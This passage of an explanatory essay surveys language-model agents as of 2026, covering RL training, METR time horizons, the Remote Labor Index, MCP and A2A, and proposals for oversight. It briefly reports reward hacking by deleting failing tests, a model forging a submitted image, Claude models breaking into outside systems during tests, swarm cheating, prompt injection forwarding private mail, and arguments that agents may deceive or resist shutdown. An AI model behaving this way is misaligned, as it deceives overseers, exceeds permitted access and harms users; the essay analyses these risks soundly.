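Nilsson had expected the general part to reason over explicit statements, and language-model agents work very differently. In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) compare how expert systems and language models handle a new fact. An expert system stores the fact as a statement that its developers can inspect and edit. If a user mentions in a prompt that a company has a new chief executive, a language model can use that information for the rest of the session, but its weights still contain the old name, so the next user will not benefit. Changing the weights requires further training, which is expensive and may change other things too.

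Developers therefore give agents a separate memory, such as a file of notes, a store of earlier experiences or a library of programs that worked before. Software retrieves whatever seems relevant and adds it to the context. Many systems measure relevance by similarity of meaning, which can miss a note the agent needs. For example, an agent asked to pay an invoice might need to know that the accounts office closes early on Fridays, but a note saying so is not very similar to the request. An agent with good notes can do part of what Nilsson wanted from an educable system.

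### Training on whole tasks

The first language-model agents used models trained to predict text and then to give single replies that people liked. Developers of popular 2023 agent programs such as AutoGPT found that these models often lost track of long tasks. From 2024, companies also trained models by reinforcement learning on problems that take many steps. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, learned in this way to reason at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method in January 2025, and developers soon applied reinforcement learning to tasks with tools, such as repairing a program or researching a question on the web.

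In DeepSeek's method, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and an automatic check gives each attempt a reward. For a programming task, the check might run a set of tests and give 1 if they all pass and 0 if they don't. The training program then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*)

Here *rᵢ* is the reward for attempt *i*. Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and the choices in the failed attempts less likely.

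If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. This helps explain why broad knowledge came first. A network with random weights will almost never repair a program by chance, but a model trained on a lot of text about programming sometimes will, and reinforcement learning can build on those successes. DeepMind's Atari agent could start from nothing because even random play earns some points in Breakout.

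One weakness of the method is that it gives credit to every choice in a successful attempt, including pointless detours. Another is that the model learns whatever passes the check. An agent that gets a program to pass by deleting the failing test earns the same reward as one that fixes the program. The method also needs a way to check the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

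### How long a task can an agent complete?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures agents by the length of the tasks they complete. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, a newsletter by foxphilip, explains the calculation. Researchers record how long skilled people take to do each task, then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as that time rises. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this chance falls to a chosen level, usually 50 per cent.

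The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

A horizon of 27 hours does not mean that an agent can reliably do everything a person does in 27 hours. The fitted curve has the form

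*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *k* determines how steeply success falls. If *k* were 1, an agent with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks of 6.75 hours, but 99 per cent of the time only at tasks of about 16 minutes. Someone who can check the result and ask for another attempt may be content with the first figure. For a payment that nobody can reverse, the second is more relevant.

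The estimates are also uncertain at the top end, because few tasks are that long. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR's older tasks had become too easy to distinguish between the best models, and the November update added longer ones.

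The tasks are mostly in software, and they include all the information a person needs to do them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours, since someone familiar with the project might be much faster. The November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. Models are improving at these too, but Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations designed by models to be useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

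### The Remote Labor Index

Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI introduced in October 2025, applies a similar measure to freelance work on computers. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, the index has 240 real projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, in 23 fields including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's instructions and files and must deliver the finished work. Human judges compare it with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

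| Date | Best agent | Projects completed acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2, which gave about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Better models explain only part of the rise. In the July tests, a second agent acted as a demanding client, checking the files against the instructions and sending the work back until it accepted the result or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety, which sponsored the judges, thought this turned extra spending into better work. The spending limit per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. The original clients had paid about $600 per project on average. US export controls interrupted the test of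 Fable 5 after 218 projects, but it would have scored 14.6 per cent even if it had failed the other 22.

The index is the best evidence so far that agents are becoming general in Nilsson's sense, because one model attempts all 23 fields without a separate program for each. It leaves out jobs that require a body and most of what an employee does besides delivering files. It also shows that AI is weak at one of the abilities Nilsson described, judging whether an answer makes sense. When the Center tried replacing the human judges with AI, the scores were nearly three times too high for GPT-5.5 and about 2.5 times too high for Opus 4.8. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a forged picture of a 3D model, and a judge could detect the forgery only by opening the model itself.

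Time horizons did not predict these results well. An agent that writes excellent software may still be poor at animation, and 新智元 reports that projects that took people longer were not consistently harder for agents. On the curve above with *k* = 1, an agent with a 27-hour horizon should succeed at about 70 per cent of tasks that take people 11.5 hours, well above 41.3 per cent.

### Work inside real organisations

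Epoch AI, a research group, tested agents on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 per cent of the criteria. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models, including the newest from the same two companies, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The two results are consistent if agents do most of a task well but leave something for a colleague to fix.

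The commentator Ramez Naam (2026) draws a harsher conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates that extend METR's chart using scores on other tests. One such estimate for September 2026 gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's data and 177 times that in Google's, which would make the real horizons about 12 and 9 minutes.

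Naam is right that success on well-specified tasks overstates what an agent can do in an office, and METR also warns of this. But the comparison uses extrapolated estimates, and the two kinds of data measure different things. A request from a colleague may be unclear, depend on last week's conversation or have no solution. A person given the same request with no background might also do badly, so part of the gap probably comes from missing context, which better access to an organisation's files could reduce.

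Many published descriptions of agents' limits are already out of date. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) described agents as fragile on tasks requiring sustained reasoning and their practical benefits as uncertain. This was fair when the best agent completed one freelance project in forty, but by November 2026 the best one completed two in five, and agents could often do a day's programming. The paper's complaint that agents may act on plausible but false information remains more accurate.

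### Alonso's list of gaps in 2026

In 2002 Alonso listed six areas that needed work before people would accept agents. Language models have solved some of these problems and made others less important, but verification and trust are still unresolved.

| Gap | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Design description | Still no agreed definition of an agent, though developers can describe an agent's role in ordinary language |
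| Verification | Open: developers can test agents and check particular actions, but cannot guarantee behaviour in general |
| Programming languages | Mostly bypassed: developers use general languages, ready-made frameworks and written instructions |
| Communication and ontologies | Largely solved for tools, partly for agents that deal with each other |
| Reuse | Largely solved: the same model and the same connections to tools work in many applications |
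| Security and trust | Open |

The vocabulary has become more confusing since 2002. Botti quotes an IBM article that calls "agentic AI" the framework and "AI agents" its building blocks, and illustrates this with a house in which separate agents control the heating, lights and appliances. He points out that researchers have long called such an arrangement a multi-agent system.

### MCP and A2A

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, standardises how an agent connects to tools and data. A bus company can run an MCP server that lists its tools, with a name, a description in ordinary language and the required inputs for each. The agent's program requests the list and adds it to the model's context. When the model chooses a tool, the program sends the server a message whose main part looks like this:

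```
"method": "tools/call",
"params": {
  "name": "find_buses",
  "arguments": {"from": "Leeds", "to": "York"}
}
```

Unlike a KQML message, this message does not identify a shared ontology. The model uses the description to infer what "from" means, as a programmer would. The designers of the 1990s needed formal definitions because their programs could not interpret descriptions written in ordinary language.

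MCP also saves work in the way a shared ontology was meant to, because each program and each service needs only one connection. A company that adopts the protocol now can immediately serve every agent that supports it. Many agents can also operate a website by looking at the screen and using a mouse and keyboard, without waiting for its owner to adopt a protocol, although the owner can try to block them.

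Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents work with each other, in April 2025. For example, a hotel's agent publishes an Agent Card describing what the agent can do and how to reach it. A traveller's agent can then send the hotel's agent a task, such as holding a room for Friday, and follow its progress. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) report in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* that more than 150 organisations had adopted A2A by 2026.

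No protocol has yet become a universal standard. Sander and colleagues compared nine actively maintained protocols, many of which overlap but don't work together. They expect several layers of protocols rather than a single one, because no protocol can maximize versatility, efficiency and ease of adoption at once. Free text can express anything, for example, but running a language model to read every message is slow and expensive.

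Messages in ordinary language can also be ambiguous. Dignum and Dignum give the example of someone who wants to avoid a visitor to the university and has an agent ask the host's agent when the visitor arrives. The host's agent should answer only if it already has the information. If it instead contacts the visitor and explains who wants to know, the result is embarrassing. Older agent languages had separate message types for requesting information an agent already has and for asking it to find out.

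### Negotiation without guarantees

A2A specifies how agents exchange offers, but not whether the offers are sensible or the outcome fair. Albayaydh and Zhao tested this with agents built on two language models. One test was a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

In such an auction, bidding the true value is always at least as good as any other bid. If a room is worth £80 to an agent and the best rival bid is £60, any bid above £60 wins the room for £60. A bid of £50 loses the room and gains nothing. If the rival bids £90, a bid of £100 wins the room, but the agent pays £10 more than the room is worth to it.

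In 30 auctions with each model, the item always went to the agent that valued it most. The auction's rules make bidding one's exact value the best strategy. One model did this every time, while the other did so only 3.3 per cent of the time, though its bids were usually close. A third test, in which three agents had to divide goods fairly, produced a usable result in only 4.2 per cent of trials.

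Albayaydh and Zhao also wrote a program that checked each message against the rules of a negotiation before delivering it. With this check, outcomes varied less for both models. Zambonelli and colleagues had proposed something similar in 2000, that the medium carrying agents' messages should enforce the rules. Checking messages this way is probably the most promising use of verification for now, because it is much easier to confirm that an offer is valid than to prove that an agent will always make good ones.

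### Verification and trust

Dignum and Dignum argue that language models make an agent harder to verify, because past behaviour does not guarantee future behaviour. An agent that books conference flights might choose a return flight after the last session one year, but the next year choose a cheaper one that misses the last day. An agent with hand-written plans may fail to find a flight, but then it stops and its user can help. A wrong booking can lead other agents to book hotels and meetings around it, and somebody then has to undo all the bookings.

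Security has become more urgent because agents now use real tools. In an attack known as prompt injection, a web page or e-mail contains text that looks like an instruction, and a model that reads it may follow it. An agent that can read private mail and send messages could then forward the mail to a stranger. Developers can limit an agent's permissions, and A2A now supports signed Agent Cards so that one agent can't easily pose as another. A signature identifies the agent's owner but doesn't show that the agent will behave well.

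Agents can also cause harm without an attacker. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged in September 2026 that its Claude models had acted recklessly during four security tests, when they discounted evidence that outside systems were real and broke into them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Sumer Vaid reported in November 2026 that, among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

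Both results fall under security and trust on Alonso's list. The 1990s designs limited the damage an agent could do mainly by restricting its abilities, but an agent that can write programs and use any website needs other limits.

### What does older agent research still offer?

Researchers who worked on agents before language models mostly agree that developers of language-model agents are neglecting their results. Botti argues that calling the new systems "agentic" hides decades of work on negotiation, trust and coordination, and that developers will repeat old mistakes if they ignore it. His example is a sales team of agents in which one finds customers, another writes to them and a third arranges calls. Dividing the work among them is a scheduling problem for which good algorithms already exist. He also wants agent researchers to adopt language models, which supply the knowledge and flexibility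 that their own systems lacked.

Bădică and colleagues report a sharper criticism from within the field, that many systems sold as teams of agents lack real autonomy and social behaviour. For example, a program's manager, programmer and tester may all be the same model given three different prompts. This can still be useful, since the model may catch errors with a fresh prompt that it would miss in a long context, but the three roles have no separate interests to negotiate.

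Dignum and Dignum propose reversing the usual design by starting from a traditional agent with explicit goals and using language models for particular parts, such as the practical details of a complicated action. The agent would then check the result. In one of their examples, an agent has to arrange a meeting with someone who is busy, and instead books one with a different person who is free. An agent with an explicit goal could detect that this is the wrong person.

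Dignum and Dignum also think agents need explicit models of social rules, because the rules matter most when people have good reasons to break them. A driver may speed to get a woman in labour to hospital. An assistant might bring coffee to a meeting but can refuse to bring it to the manager's home. They doubt that a model can learn such exceptions reliably from data, because the exceptions are rare and varied.

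This last argument seems weak. Programmers could never finish writing down the exceptions to rules, but people discuss them constantly in the text that language models learn from. The proposal to start from a traditional agent has a similar problem, because somebody would again have to write its goals and plans for every kind of job. The case for explicit checks is much stronger, because a few lines of ordinary code can check every time that a flight leaves after the conference ends.

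Some researchers favour a compromise, often called neuro-symbolic AI, in which the language model translates a request into formal terms and a conventional solver does the reasoning. A solver can guarantee that a delivery schedule meets every deadline the model gives it, but it can't detect a deadline the model left out. The compromise works best where people can state the problem exactly, as in scheduling, and is less useful to an agent deciding how to answer an angry customer.

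### The era of experience

Alonso's belief that AI should learn by interacting with its environment returned in a stronger form in David Silver and Richard Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argued that learning from human text was reaching its limits, because companies had used most of the best text and a system that only imitates people cannot discover what nobody knows. They expected future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, over months or years, with rewards that come from the world.

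One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then generated some 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. Another is an agent that helps someone get fitter. Its reward might come from measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps, while the user's feedback determines how much each one counts.

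AlphaProof is strong evidence for Silver and Sutton's argument in domains where a program can check every step, and the rise in coding ability since 2024 also supports it. The fitness agent is a harder case because its results take months to appear, many other things affect them, and drugs as well as exercise can lower a user's heart rate. User feedback can correct a bad measure only if the user notices the problem.

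Silver and Sutton also differ from Alonso on the starting point. They accept that human text gave agents broad knowledge, and want experience to take them further. In 2002 Alonso had no agents with such knowledge to start from. If agents learn from experience only after long training on human text, interaction may be the best way to extend general competence but not the best way to begin developing it.

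### A scientist that does not act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues thought this was the wrong direction. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they argued that an agent trained to maximise reward may learn to deceive people or resist being switched off, because either could help it earn more reward. They proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions but have no goals of its own.

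It would consider many theories that fit the data, and weight its answer by how probable each one is. It could also supervise agents by estimating the risk of a proposed action:

*P*(harm | action) = Σ *P*(theory | data) × *P*(harm | action, theory)

The sum covers all the theories, with the chance of harm under each weighted by that theory's probability. Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder. Under one theory, which has a probability of 0.9, the files are temporary copies and the chance of harm is 0.001. Under the other, which has a probability of 0.1, some are originals and the chance of harm is 0.4. The total is 0.0009 + 0.04 = 0.0409, or about 4 per cent. If the limit is 1 per cent, the system blocks the deletion, even though it is safe under the most likely theory. Etzioni and Weld had wanted a softbot that would refuse to destroy files, and this calculation is one way to decide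 when it should refuse.

One objection is that a good question-answering system can easily be turned into an agent. ReAct did this with a text predictor, and anyone with access to a Scientist AI could do the same. Bengio and colleagues can reply that the system would at least have no hidden goals, and that its owners could control who uses it. That would reduce the danger of building an agent by accident, but not the danger from people who want to build one.

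Silver and Sutton's argument suggests another objection, that scientists learn by doing experiments. A Scientist AI could propose experiments for people to run, which would keep people in control but slow the work. The delay might be acceptable in medicine, where trials already take years, but it would matter much more in programming, where an agent can run a thousand tests while a person reads the first result. Customers who want a finished program will also not be satisfied with advice on how to write it, even if that advice is well calibrated.

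### How much autonomy should agents have?

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, accept agents but want to limit their autonomy. They distinguish five levels by how much of a program's course the model controls:

| Level | What the model controls |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Only its own output |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes |
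| Tool call | Which tool the program uses, and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue, and what to do next |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs without fixed limits |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the more control people give up, the greater the risks to them. An inaccurate answer is a nuisance if a person reads it first, but an agent may act on it before anyone has read it. The paper cites a 1980 incident in which American computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Officers found the error by checking other sources, a step that a fully autonomous system might not have included.

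The example is a good argument against automating decisions that are both catastrophic and irreversible. It applies much less to an agent that repairs a program in a sealed test environment, where a person can discard the result. Agents that write and run their own code are now among the most useful. They belong to the highest level unless somebody has limited where the code can run and what it can access.

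Keeping a person in charge also becomes harder as tasks grow longer. If an agent takes 400 actions and a person spends a minute reviewing each, the review takes nearly seven hours, and few people would still be reading carefully by the end. Reviewing only actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments, deletions and messages to strangers, would take a small fraction of that time. But somebody has to list those actions in advance, and the list may miss some because the most useful agents will find ways of doing a job that nobody anticipated.
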